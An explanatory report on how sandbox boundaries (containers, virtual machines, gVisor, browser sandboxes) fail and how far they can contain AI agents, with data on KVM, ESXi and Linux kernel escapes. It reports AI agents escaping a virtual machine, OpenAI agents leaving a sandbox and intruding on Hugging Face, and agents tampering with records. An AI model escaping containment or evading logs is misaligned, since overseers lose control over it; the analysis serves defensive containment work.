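# How often sandbox boundaries fail, and how far AI containment can rely on them

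## What is a sandbox boundary, and what counts as its failure?

A sandbox is an environment that runs untrusted code while limiting what that code can reach. Cloud companies use sandboxes to run many customers' programs on one machine, browsers use them to open untrusted web pages, and AI developers use them to let models write and run software. The boundary is the mechanism that enforces the limits. Code inside a sandbox escapes when it gains access that the boundary should have denied. AI researchers also use the word "sandbox" for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026, *AI Sandboxes*), but the older security meaning is the one relevant to containment.

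Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line) to find errors in a spreadsheet of sales figures. The agent writes a short program and runs it before anyone has read it. The program may contain an accidental error. It may also be hostile, either because text hidden in the spreadsheet steered the model (prompt injection) or because the model is pursuing something its operator does not want. A human attacker usually has to break in before running code on someone else's machine, but an agent is given that ability by design. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that what matters is whether the agent can get out of the sandbox.

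### Kernels, processes and privileges

The agent's program runs as a process, which is a running program together with the memory the operating system has set aside for it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, network and memory and divides them among all processes. A privilege is permission to do something that ordinary code may not do, such as reading another user's files.

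The processor enforces the split with two modes, described in the textbook chapter *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019). In user mode, the processor stops a process that tries to operate the disk directly. In kernel mode, code can do anything. A process that needs a file therefore makes a system call, which uses a special instruction to switch the processor to kernel mode and jump to code that the kernel selected when the machine started. The kernel checks the request, does the work and returns control to the process. Most operating systems offer a few hundred such calls.

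A single missed check in the kernel can break a sandbox boundary. When a process asks the kernel to write data to a file, it supplies the data's memory address. If the kernel doesn't check that the address belongs to the process, the process can read the kernel's own memory, and usually every other program's memory too.

Even a kernel with no flaws does little to protect a user's data from an AI agent, because an ordinary process runs with the privileges of whoever started it. The agent's program can therefore read that person's documents, passwords and keys. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox, so they seem to accept this risk.

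### How three designs separate code from its host

The machine that runs a sandbox is the host. The system running inside the sandbox is the guest.

A container is a group of processes that the host's own kernel isolates. The kernel gives the agent's program a private view of files, processes and network settings, limits its use of memory and processor time, and may filter its system calls. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin from the US standards agency, that a container's image should hold only the application and its libraries, while the host's kernel supplies everything else. The container has no kernel of its own, so the agent's program uses the same kernel as every other program on the machine. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, describe such a program as "only one system call away from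 host compromise".

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, presents that kernel with what looks like a separate computer. When the agent's program opens the spreadsheet, its system call goes to the guest kernel, which reads from a virtual disk, and the hypervisor or its supporting software then carries out a matching read on the host. A program that takes over the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the software that imitates disks and network cards, to reach the host. One such escape may expose every virtual machine on the server, as Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath (2026) point out in their survey *From Hypervisor to Container*. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a virtual machine with few features, which leaves less code to attack.

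gVisor falls between the two designs. It is an ordinary program that reimplements the Linux kernel's interface and answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself, making a restricted set of its own calls to the host when it needs something. If the agent's program asks for its process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table, and no call reaches the host kernel.

A browser sandbox removes nearly all of a process's privileges, so the process must request any other access it needs. If the agent had written its program as JavaScript in a web page, Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, would run it in a restricted "target" process. Chromium's *Sandbox* documentation describes a privileged "broker" process that checks the target's requests against a fixed policy, then performs or refuses them. In-language sandboxes such as WebAssembly instead place the boundary in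 the runtime that executes the code.

### The trusted computing base and the attack surface

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware, firmware and software. The attack surface is all the code and services that untrusted code can reach and try to exploit. NIST's *attack surface* entry covers points where an attacker can extract data as well as points of entry. The firmware that starts a machine is part of the trusted computing base even if the agent's program cannot reach it.

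For a container, the trusted computing base includes the whole host kernel. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025), whose company sells a competing hypervisor, blame this for the frequency of container escapes. They also note that KVM, the hypervisor beneath Firecracker, is part of Linux, so a virtual machine can depend on the host's kernel too. The more reliable difference between containers and virtual machines is how much of the host kernel the guest can reach.

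In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured part of the difference by running the same Python data-analysis job in five products designed for AI-written code and recording the system calls that reached the host. The Firecracker process made 13 distinct kinds of call and the container made 62. A filter limited Firecracker to 55 kinds whatever the workload, while the container product applied no filter. These counts are a rough guide to exposure, because a single call can lead to a lot of code, and gVisor's *Security Model* warns that the code imitating a virtual device can be more complex than a simple system call.

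### Lampson's confinement problem

A sandbox with no openings would be easy to defend but useless. The agent's program has to read the spreadsheet and return its findings, and it may have to download a software library. It does each of these through a permitted channel, which is a service or connection that the sandboxed code is allowed to use.

Lampson (1973) first stated the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a service program that belongs to someone else, and wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson described several ways the program could leak the data, even assuming it can read only what the customer grants it. It could write to a file in its owner's directory, send a message, or encode data in the bill. It could also make a shared file look busy or free, so that another program can read the data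 one bit at a time, or vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that an accomplice can time the slowdown.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this. Lampson called this total isolation and rejected it as "quite impractical", because even input, output and a turn on the processor involve the supervisor, the counterpart of today's kernel. His alternative lets the program call a supervisor that the customer trusts, provided the supervisor blocks every route out. He sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the system. The customer must dictate in advance what the service puts into the bill and the load, if necessary by having the supervisor slow the program down. Lampson thought this feasible but doubted that any rigorous method could find every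 channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the easier goal of limiting how much the covert channels can carry.

That standard is stricter than the one most sandboxes try to meet. If the agent's program stays in its container but posts the sales figures to a website it is allowed to visit, it has not escaped, yet confinement in Lampson's sense has failed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly states that sandboxing AI agents works only if every relevant effect passes through a control.

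### Four kinds of failure

A flaw in the boundary is an error in the code that enforces it, like the unchecked memory address. Dirty COW, a timing error in the Linux kernel, let an ordinary program take control of memory belonging to the system. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet patched when an attacker uses it. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its arrival on a given machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of the underlying isolation software released fixes on the day they announced the flaws, as would be expected under coordinated disclosure. The products built on that software lagged by 0 to more than 471 days, though outsiders could not determine the lag for one hosted service.

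A misconfiguration is a setting that weakens an otherwise sound boundary, so a sandbox can be weak even if the kernel has no bugs. Daytona, the container product in the same comparison, started its containers in "privileged" mode, which turns off the default system-call filter and other protections. Operators could change this only by editing the product's source code.

Code can abuse a permitted channel in two ways. It can send data out while using the channel as its builders intended, as Lampson's service does with the bill. It can also exploit a flaw in the service at the other end. OpenAI has reported that its agents left their sandbox this way, through a previously unknown flaw in a package service, before intruding on the AI platform Hugging Face. gVisor's developers make the general point that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

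A sandbox can leak information through hardware even when its own code has no mistakes. Programs on one processor may share its caches, which are small stores of recently used data, and one program can learn about another by timing its own access to them. Indirect leaks like this are called side channels. gVisor leaves the defense against them to the host and the hardware. Moore and Zenla put them outside their threat model as "unavoidable on shared infrastructure". Andronchik and Lokhmakov, and Marchand and colleagues, also exclude them. The results of these three studies are therefore not evidence that sandboxes are safe from side channels.

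Some bugs in sandbox software don't breach the sandbox boundary. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy separates flaws that affect the host or neighboring sandboxes from those that stay within one sandbox, such as a program gaining full control of its own guest. The number of failures therefore depends on which categories are counted. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 11 published flaws in five isolation engines over the two years to May 2026. They classed seven as escapes, three as leaks of host information and one as internal to the sandbox. Two of the seven were only potential escapes because nobody had published a complete working attack.

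### Why "how often" has no single answer

Published flaws are the easiest thing to count, and most have a number in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. But the count rises with the effort people put into looking. Libkrun, one of the engines in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's set, had no published flaws, and its developers also ran no fuzzer, a tool that feeds software malformed input to find bugs. The two researchers call the zero "the absence of a finding" and leave libkrun out of their ranking.

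Paid demonstrations in contests and bounty programs are stronger evidence, but only that someone built a working escape under known rules for a known prize. They don't show how often boundaries fail, because organizers choose the targets and the prize affects who enters. An unclaimed prize may mean that the boundary is strong or that people who could break it had better offers elsewhere.

Real-world attacks are evidence of actual harm, but we know only about the ones someone noticed. Lampson observed that customers generally get no sign that their data has leaked.

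Only the escapes-per-attempt measure has a known number of tries. Marchand and colleagues gave each model five runs at each task and counted a run as a success only if the model retrieved a secret from a file on the host, outside the container. But they planted a known type of weakness in every task, so their rates measure the attacker's skill rather than how often real boundaries contain such weaknesses.

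A simple model relates these measures. Let *q* be the chance that a boundary has a flaw within the attacker's reach, and *p* the chance that one attempt on such a boundary succeeds, independently of other attempts. The chance of at least one escape in *n* attempts is then *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ). If *p* is 1 percent, a hundred attempts on a flawed boundary have about a 63 percent chance of producing an escape, while a boundary with no reachable flaw holds however many attempts are made. Published flaws and paid demonstrations are mainly evidence about *q*, and tests with planted weaknesses are mainly evidence about *p*. The number of attacks seen in use depends on both, as well as on the number of attempts and the chance of detection. All four sources miss flaws that attackers keep secret and escapes that nobody detects.

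### A guarantee and a costly boundary

A guarantee rules out a stated set of actions for every possible program, as long as its assumptions hold. Chromium's designers aim for "hard guarantees", which their documentation says depend on an operating system without relevant bugs, correctly set permissions, and no third-party software that weakens the guarantees. Formal proof can establish that code meets a specification, but it also rests on assumptions.

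The developers of gVisor (2019) assumed that any boundary might fall "with enough time and resources", so they tried to make an attack as slow and expensive as they could. This protection depends on the attacker's budget as well as on the code. Many of the runs in Marchand and colleagues' tests cost about a dollar. At that price, the same boundary that deterred people whose time was expensive may deter less.

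The usual response is defense in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that one failure does not cause the harm. This works only to the extent that the safeguards fail independently. Nested containers, for example, share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw may open both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

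## How often are virtual machines escaped?

Between June and November 2026, researchers published five escapes from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Attackers have used flaws in ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for company servers, and may have had a working escape for a year or more before ESXi users got a warning. There are still very few confirmed attacks, but that is reassuring only if other attacks would have been noticed.

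### What a guest can reach

An escape usually begins with an error in the software on the host that interprets the guest's requests.

Emulated devices are the oldest source of escapes. On Linux, the program that imitates a guest's disk, graphics card and network card is often QEMU, which runs alongside KVM. QEMU must handle any command a real device might receive, in any order, from a guest that may be hostile. Much of the hardware it imitates is also decades old, including the Cirrus graphics card and the NE2000 network card. Baviskar and colleagues mention escapes through QEMU's versions of both.

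Most flaws in this code do not lead to an escape. *Breaking Isolation* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 134 published QEMU flaws from 2019 to 2024 by their effect on memory. Thirty-two could corrupt a pointer, a stored memory address that the program later follows, and 18 could corrupt other data. The other 84, about 63 percent, corrupted nothing. They were mainly crashes, logic errors and information leaks, although a leak can help an attacker exploit a second flaw. The public register also misses some flaws. Baviskar and colleagues report that V-SHUTTLE, a fuzzer that follows the structure of virtual devices, found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, which received only 17 CVE numbers.

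Memory management is a smaller target, but an error there can be worse, because on Linux this code runs in the host's kernel, while QEMU runs as an ordinary process. The hypervisor gives each guest a range of addresses that look like physical memory. When the guest uses one, the processor finds the real location on the host in a table that the hypervisor controls. A guest can't read another customer's memory because no entry in its table leads there. If an error lets the guest write its own entries, or makes the processor follow the wrong table, the table no longer protects other customers' memory.

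Tracking memory gets harder when a guest runs its own virtual machines, which is called nested virtualization. A customer might do this to start microVMs on a rented cloud server. The guest keeps a memory table for its inner guests, but the processor can't use that table directly because its entries point to what the guest treats as physical memory, not to real addresses on the host. KVM has to combine it with the host's table for the guest into a third, "shadow" table, and update the shadow table whenever the guest changes its own table. An untrusted guest can therefore trigger some of the most complex code in the host's kernel.

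Networking code handles every packet a guest sends, and hosts often do part of this work in the kernel for speed. Convenience features such as a shared clipboard, shared folders and dragging files between windows are also exposed, because they are designed to carry data across the boundary.

A recurring error in all this code involves timing. The host must read the guest's memory to serve it, but the guest can change that memory at any moment, so the host may check a request correctly and then act on an altered version of it. *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a flaw of this type in Linux's networking code, where a guest could alter packets after the kernel had approved them. One of the ESXi flaws that attackers used was also of this type. Ordinary testing tends to miss such errors because they appear only when two events happen in a particular order.

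### From random testing to prize contests

*An Empirical Study into the Security Exposure to Hosts of Hostile Virtualized Environments* (2007) was an early and broad test of whether virtual machines could contain hostile code. Tavis Ormandy of Google read source code and fed popular products random instructions and device commands. None of the products withstood the tests, and some of the flaws could have let an attacker take over the host. Few attacks take less effort than random input, so the products had probably received little hostile testing.

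Emulated devices were still a weak point eight years later. VENOM, a flaw made public in May 2015, was in QEMU's virtual floppy disk drive. According to DigitalOcean's *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015), the newest hosts in the company's cloud confined the QEMU process with access rules, which would keep an attacker who took over QEMU away from the host and from other customers. An attacker who escaped a virtual machine on such a host would still have been inside a second sandbox. This was the company's own assessment, and its wording implied that older hosts still lacked the protection.

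The Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers who break into up-to-date products on stage. On the first day of the 2025 contest in Berlin, a team earned $40,000 by escaping from VirtualBox, Oracle's desktop hypervisor, and running code on the host. The contest's first successful attack on ESXi, VMware's server hypervisor, came at the same event and earned $150,000.

Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reports that ESXi was exploited again in May 2026. Nguyen Hoang Thach of the firm STARLabs SG won $200,000 for an ESXi exploit that also ran code in another tenant's virtual machine. That was about 15 percent of the $1,298,250 that the contest paid for 47 zero-days. Another contestant could not get an ESXi exploit working in the time allowed.

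One success and one failure on the same day can't be read as a 50 percent escape rate, because contestants spend weeks or months building an exploit and enter when they think it works. A failure at the contest mostly reflects an unreliable exploit. The prizes are slightly better evidence of how hard escapes are. An ESXi escape earned several times as much as a VirtualBox escape, which fits the view that server hypervisors are harder to break, though organizers also pay more for targets that matter more to businesses.

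### Attacks on ESXi

On March 4, 2025, VMware published fixes for three flaws that Microsoft's threat researchers had reported and attackers were already using. *The Great VM Escape*, an account of a later intrusion by the security firm Huntress, explains what each flaw let attackers do. ESXi runs a separate host process for each virtual machine to handle slower devices and features such as the clipboard, and it sandboxes that process. One flaw, in the file-sharing feature, leaked the process's memory. Another, in the channel for messages between guest and host, let an attacker run code inside the process. The third let that code escape the sandbox, the second boundary between guest and host, and reach the ESXi kernel.

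In December 2025, Huntress caught an intruder using a toolkit that appears to exploit the same three flaws from March. Huntress has only moderate confidence in this match, because it inferred it from the toolkit's behavior and could not confirm the underlying errors. The intruder had probably entered through a company's remote-access VPN, and had taken over an administrator's account before running the toolkit from a Windows server inside a virtual machine. Huntress stopped the intrusion, which it thinks could have ended in ransomware.

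The toolkit covered 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to version 8.0, whose memory layouts had been worked out in advance. It failed on any other build. Some of the developer's folder names were in Chinese, but the instructions were in English, so Huntress suggested that the developer may have meant to sell or share it. If so, other groups may have used it as well. Versions 6.x and earlier no longer receive fixes, so servers running them remain vulnerable.

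Huntress dates the toolkit from file paths left in its programs. One path includes a folder dated November 2, 2023, and a project folder named for virtual machine escape, although the program built there only passes commands to a host the attacker already controls. The path of the exploit itself includes a folder dated February 19, 2024, and another whose Chinese name means "All version escape - delivery". Huntress concludes that the exploit was potentially a zero-day for over a year before VMware's disclosure.

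That conclusion is plausible, but the dates are weaker evidence than they look, because people type folder names by hand. The path of the attack code also names ESXi 8.0 Update 3, which reached customers only in June 2024, so the version that Huntress caught was probably finished after the date on its folder. That version could have predated the disclosure by about eight months at most, even if the project began much earlier. Either way, the March 2025 advisory establishes that attackers had a zero-day escape from a widely used server hypervisor. How long they had it and how many victims it reached remain uncertain.

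### Five escapes from KVM

Google depends on KVM for Android and its cloud, and its kvmCTF program pays outsiders to find flaws in it. Participants get a virtual machine on a dedicated server and try to break out. In October 2023, Google announced a prize of $99,999 for a full escape, as SecurityWeek reported. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), published when the program launched the following June, listed $250,000 for a full escape and smaller prizes down to $10,000 for a limited ability to read host memory. The program rewards only zero-days in the kernel's KVM code, not flaws in QEMU, so it doesn't test the emulated devices where Ormandy and the discoverers of VENOM found their flaws.

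Two years after the launch, Google paid the full $250,000 for an escape called Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found an error in the code that maintains shadow tables. It could make KVM treat one kind of table page as another and keep using memory it had already released, a flaw called a use-after-free. The error had been in Linux since August 2010.

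Januscape was one of five. Four lay in KVM itself:

| Escape | Published in 2026 | Location of the flaw | Age when fixed | Host it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | June | Emulated interrupt controller | 2 years | Arm |
| Januscape | July | Shadow tables | Almost 16 years | Intel or AMD, with nested virtualization |
| Zapscape | August | Shadow tables | Almost 6 years | Intel or AMD, with nested virtualization |
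| CVE-2026-99312 | November | Switching between memory tables | Almost 4 years | AMD, with nested virtualization |

PwnEscape, the networking flaw, followed in October. It let a skilled attacker read host memory and potentially change it in order to run code.

All four KVM flaws require root (full administrative control) inside the guest. This is a weak barrier because root is common on rented cloud servers, as The Hacker News (2026) noted in its report on Januscape, and an AI agent that has to install software will often have it too. Switching off nested virtualization, which the host's operator controls, is a more useful defense. It blocks the three flaws that affect Intel or AMD hosts, but also breaks the work of customers who need the feature. The fourth flaw, ITScape, has no such remedy. Virtual machines on Arm hosts rely on the faulty component, so operators can only patch and restart,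 according to *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, an advisory from the virtualization software vendor VirtFusion.

Kim has published a complete demonstration of Zapscape but not of Januscape. His public Januscape demonstration only crashes the host, which takes down every other virtual machine on it. He says a second, unreleased exploit runs code on the host as root. The Zapscape demonstration runs commands on the host, but Kim cautioned that it would need adapting before it worked in a real cloud (The Hacker News, 2026).

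KVM hosts that offered nested virtualization had a reachable flaw for most of the sixteen years without a published escape through the shadow tables, although that record might have looked good. In hindsight, *q*, the chance of a reachable flaw, was 1 for those hosts. Their safety depended on nobody finding the flaw, or on anyone who found it not using it.

Programmers keep adding new flaws, so fixing old ones does not steadily reduce the number that remain. The code behind ITScape dates from April 2024. The November flaw was introduced in 2022, when a developer fixing a different security error in nested virtualization overlooked one pointer.

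A cluster of five also doesn't mean that KVM suddenly got worse in 2026, because the count depends on where researchers look. Kim found ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape. If he had spent those months on another project, the count for the summer might have been zero, even though the same flaws would have been there. After his first discovery in the shadow tables, he had reason to look there again, and other researchers had reason to follow him.

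Fixes took long enough to reach users that some Linux releases were still vulnerable when the flaws became public. The fix for Januscape entered Linux's public source code on June 19, where anyone could study it, and reached the stable versions on July 4. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) still listed fixes as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases in its table on July 11, five days after the flaw became public. Three Debian releases were still vulnerable when Kim published a working demonstration of Zapscape on August 6.

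Arnold also warns that a hostile program might use Januscape to take over a host that runs no virtual machines, if ordinary users have permission to start one. Ordinary containers lack that permission, but "privileged" containers may have it. Leaving a hypervisor available can therefore weaken a machine's other boundaries.

### Escapes between cloud customers

A cloud customer's main worry is an attack by another customer on the same server. The closest public example came in November 2026, when researchers from Terra Security rented a virtual machine from DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from inside it. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), such memory can include other customers' virtual machines when the server is shared. The researchers reported the flaw through DigitalOcean's bounty program.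 They tried changing host memory only on their own server, where the guest altered 32 bytes of the host's running kernel.

This is stronger evidence than a contest or a laboratory demonstration, because the target was a commercial cloud in its normal configuration. But the researchers also checked other providers, and the flaw did not affect many of them, since their AMD machines did not offer nested virtualization. DigitalOcean patched its servers before the details came out, without interrupting customers.

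The Linux kernel's security team scored the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave it a preliminary 5.6. Red Hat assumed that the flaw could only crash a machine, although DigitalOcean had confirmed the exploit on its own hosts. Anyone who counted escapes by searching for high severity scores could have missed this one if they used Red Hat's score.

There appears to be no public confirmation that a malicious customer of Amazon, Microsoft or Google has ever used a hypervisor flaw to reach another customer's machine. The warnings about the 2026 flaws report no attacks either. In its *Cybersecurity Announcement*, UW–Madison said it knew of no attacks that used Januscape, and VirtFusion told its customers the same about the November flaw.

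The relevant measure is the number of escapes per serious attempt by someone with the skill to succeed, but no provider publishes the number of attempts. Comparing the handful of known attacks with all the computing done in virtual machines is misleading, because nearly all of that computing is done by ordinary programs that never try to get out. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker alone was handling trillions of requests a month, so even a thousand undiscovered escapes a year would be a tiny fraction of the total.

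### Are escapes rare or just hard to see?

Attackers probably seldom try to escape virtual machines. An escape that can win $250,000 from Google is expensive to develop, and each use risks exposing it. Attackers also usually have easier routes. The intruder whom Huntress caught got in through a VPN and had an administrator's password before trying the hypervisor. Failed attempts can also attract attention. An attacker who triggers the Januscape flaw will usually crash the host, and a provider would probably investigate if its servers kept crashing under one customer's virtual machine.

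But a successful attacker may leave little evidence. The ESXi toolkit restored the settings it had changed, and its remote-control program would disappear when the host restarted. The attacker's commands traveled over a direct link between guest and host, outside the network, so firewalls and network monitors could not detect them. For the November KVM flaw, The Hacker News reported that no guidance exists for detecting past attempts. Affected providers such as DigitalOcean would struggle to establish that nobody had used the flaw during the four years it was present.

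Huntress also had an advantage that a cloud provider normally lacks. Its security tools were already running inside the victim's Windows virtual machines and had blocked the intruder's attempt to change a password. In a public cloud, the attacker can rent the virtual machine, and then no defender is watching inside it. A company that runs its own AI agents is better placed than a cloud provider because it owns the virtual machine and can record what the agent does there, at least until the agent gains enough control to interfere with the records.

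The less likely an escape is to become public, the weaker the evidence from a lack of reports. Suppose that *e* escapes have happened and that each had a chance *d* of becoming public, independently of the rest. The chance of hearing about none of them is (1 − *d*)ᵉ. If *e* is 20, that chance is about one in a million when *d* is 50 percent and about 36 percent when *d* is 5 percent. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack when they demand a ransom, so the lack of reports is good evidence that criminals are not regularly using escapes to encrypt the servers of large clouds. It is poor evidence about spies who read another customer's memory and leave.

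The argument that escapes are rare also depends on skilled human labor being expensive, and that expense is falling. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that an AI agent escaped from a QEMU and KVM virtual machine three times, at first using flaws that others had already disclosed and finally using new ones. Attackers have had little reason to spend months on a hypervisor when they could use a stolen password instead. An agent inside a virtual machine has no such alternative unless its operator has left one open, and it may be able to keep trying as long as someone pays for the computing time.

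## How often do containers and kernel permissions fail?

A program in a container can escape through a single flaw in the host's Linux kernel, and by late 2026 AI tools were finding hundreds of such flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports that one run of the company's models confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. Few of the exploits worked on a test system that exposes less of the kernel. A container's security therefore depends heavily on which parts of the kernel its operator leaves exposed and how soon fixes arrive.

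### How the kernel makes a container

A Linux container combines several separate kernel restrictions, because Linux has no single feature that creates one. A program called the container runtime sets up these restrictions, then starts the untrusted code under them.

Namespaces control what a process can see. The kernel keeps separate lists of processes, disks and network connections for each namespace, and shows a process only the lists for its own namespaces. If the agent with the spreadsheet checks which programs are running, it sees only those in its container. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the container can use. They stop a runaway program from using up what other programs on the machine need, but they do little to prevent theft.

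Linux capabilities split root's power into about 40 permissions, such as loading code into the kernel or changing network settings. Code that runs as root inside a container normally holds only some of them. Seccomp, the Linux system-call filter, restricts the calls a process may make. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Many hosts also use SELinux or AppArmor, which check access to files and other resources against rules the administrator set.

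The kernel enforces each of these restrictions by checking a record in its own memory. An attacker who can write to that memory can change the record of which user a process belongs to, which capabilities it holds or which namespace it is in. The layers provide defense in depth against a careless program or one wrong setting, but a kernel flaw can defeat them all at once, as a common-cause failure. Schneier (2026), in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, points out how many kinds of code now run on a shared kernel, including build jobs that run strangers' programs and AI agents with command-line access.

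The restrictions protect the kernel mainly by keeping a program away from kernel code that may contain flaws. Android apps share the phone's kernel under similar restrictions, so researchers can use them to measure this protection. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) began with 10,301 kernel flaws that had received public numbers between January 2024 and September 2026. After several rounds of screening, AI agents tried to trigger 152 of them from an ordinary app and succeeded with 38. Permission checks accounted for more than 60 percent of the failures, and disabled kernel features for about 20 percent. The true number of reachable flaws is probably higher than 38, because the screening also discarded flaws that could only crash the phone and the agents may have missed some triggers. Even so, most kernel flaws appear to be out of reach of a well-restricted program.

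User namespaces, a Linux isolation feature, can also weaken isolation. A user namespace lets an ordinary program act as root over its own private resources but not over the rest of the machine. This is safer than giving a container real root, but it also lets the program reach networking and other kernel code that Linux would otherwise reserve for administrators. An attacker can then exploit flaws in that code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux releases, advises administrators to deny untrusted users the capability to manage networks (Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*).

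### What Google's bounties bought

In 2020 Google began paying outsiders who broke into kCTF, a test installation of the service it sells for running containers. It raised the top reward from $50,000 in 2021 to about $133,000 in August 2022. Koczka (2023) reported in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that by June 2023 Google had paid out $1.8 million and received 42 exploits for the Linux kernel. That is around $43,000 per exploit if all the money went to those 42.

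Sixty percent of the submissions from the year before June 2023 used io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that saves time by letting programs hand over disk and network requests in batches. Google paid about $1 million in rewards for those submissions. Google had also built experimental mitigations, which change the kernel to make common attack techniques harder, and every submission that beat them used io_uring.

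Google concluded that only trusted components should use io_uring. It disabled io_uring on its production servers and in ChromeOS, and blocked Android apps from reaching it. This easily removed a large part of the observed risk, but the 60 percent figure probably overstates the lasting benefit. Contestants look where flaws are easiest to find, and they could search elsewhere once io_uring was disabled.

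In the same month, Google shifted its attention from the container service to the kernel and renamed the contest kernelCTF. Early kernelCTF rules, from when Linux 6.1 was the main version under test, offered $21,337 for exploiting a kernel with io_uring disabled. An entrant could add $10,000 for an exploit that worked at least 90 percent of the time, $20,000 for one that needed no user namespaces and $20,000 for a zero-day. The total of $71,337 is well below the $250,000 that Google offers for a full escape from KVM. Google paid only for the first exploit of each kernel version on this target, and a new version arrived every two to four weeks, so it could pay for at most 13 to 26 exploits a year, however many flaws the kernel contained.

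The 2026 figures suggest that such limits matter. Contestants had demonstrated 26 privilege-escalation exploits at kernelCTF that year by early November, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language account of OpenAI's project. Such exploits give a user permissions that the account should not have. OpenAI's models produced 21 that worked in the same hardened environment, nearly as many as the contest had produced by then.

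OpenAI examined about 7 percent of the kernel's code and found 1,724 flaws. For 948 of these, the models built exploits that gave an ordinary user root access on standard versions of Linux with the usual protections switched on. The cost was $1,279 per exploit, while security contests pay prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for similar work.

If OpenAI tried all 948 exploits in the kernelCTF environment, only 21, or about 2 percent, worked there. This is good evidence that cutting the attack surface helps. Neither count gives a rate of container escape, because a container's default filter would have stopped some of the 948, and a container with loose settings would have stopped fewer. The 21 still matter despite being a small share, since an attacker needs only one working exploit.

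### Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Dirty COW, the timing error mentioned earlier, entered Linux in 2007. Developers fixed it in October 2016 after the researcher Phil Oester caught an attacker using it. Dirty Pipe, which let an ordinary process overwrite files it had permission only to read, was in Linux from 2020 to 2022. The programmer Max Kellermann discovered it while investigating why a customer's log files kept getting corrupted.

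Copy Fail, which became public on April 29, 2026, has a similar effect. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory and runs programs from those copies. An ordinary user could become root by altering the copy of a program that runs with root's privileges. The file on disk stayed the same, so security tools that check files on disk would miss the attack. The flaw arose from three kernel changes, in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each harmless alone (The Hacker News, 2026).

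Copy Fail did not depend on lucky timing or on details of one particular kernel version, as older kernel exploits often did. A single short script worked on all four distributions (packaged versions of Linux) that its discoverers tested. They found it with about an hour of AI scanning of the kernel's cryptography code. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* page ranks container clusters and agent sandboxes among the systems to patch first, because all containers on a host share the same file copies in memory. Default container settings did not stop the exploit. Schneier notes that the standard filter in Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers, did not block the system call involved.

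Two days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. CISA gave no details, and Microsoft said it was seeing only preliminary testing. Nobody had publicly established that attackers had used the flaw to escape a container.

Dirty Frag followed on May 7, when many Linux users were still waiting for Copy Fail updates. It combines two flaws in networking code. Hyunwoo Kim, who later found three of the year's KVM escapes, discovered it and agreed to keep the details secret until fixes were ready, but the embargo broke and a working exploit became public with no patch available. The security firm Field Effect reports that Microsoft saw attackers use Dirty Frag after they had broken into machines by other means. Microsoft (2026) described an active campaign on May 8, one day after disclosure.

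The most instructive of the other flaws revealed over the summer was GhostLock, which an AI tool from the firm Nebula Security found in code that coordinates programs sharing data. The flaw gave an ordinary user root in about five seconds, with a reported success rate of 97 percent, and attackers could also use it to escape containers (Whittaker, 2026, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*). In September, CISA added three more kernel flaws to its list, which together let attackers read memory, change it or crash a machine (Arghire, 2026, *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*).

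GhostLock had been in Linux since 2011, so an administrator who installed every update on the day it came out would still have run a vulnerable kernel for fifteen years. Like the KVM hosts with the old shadow-table flaws, such a machine was safe only while nobody found and exploited the flaw.

### Nearly 2,000 flaws per release

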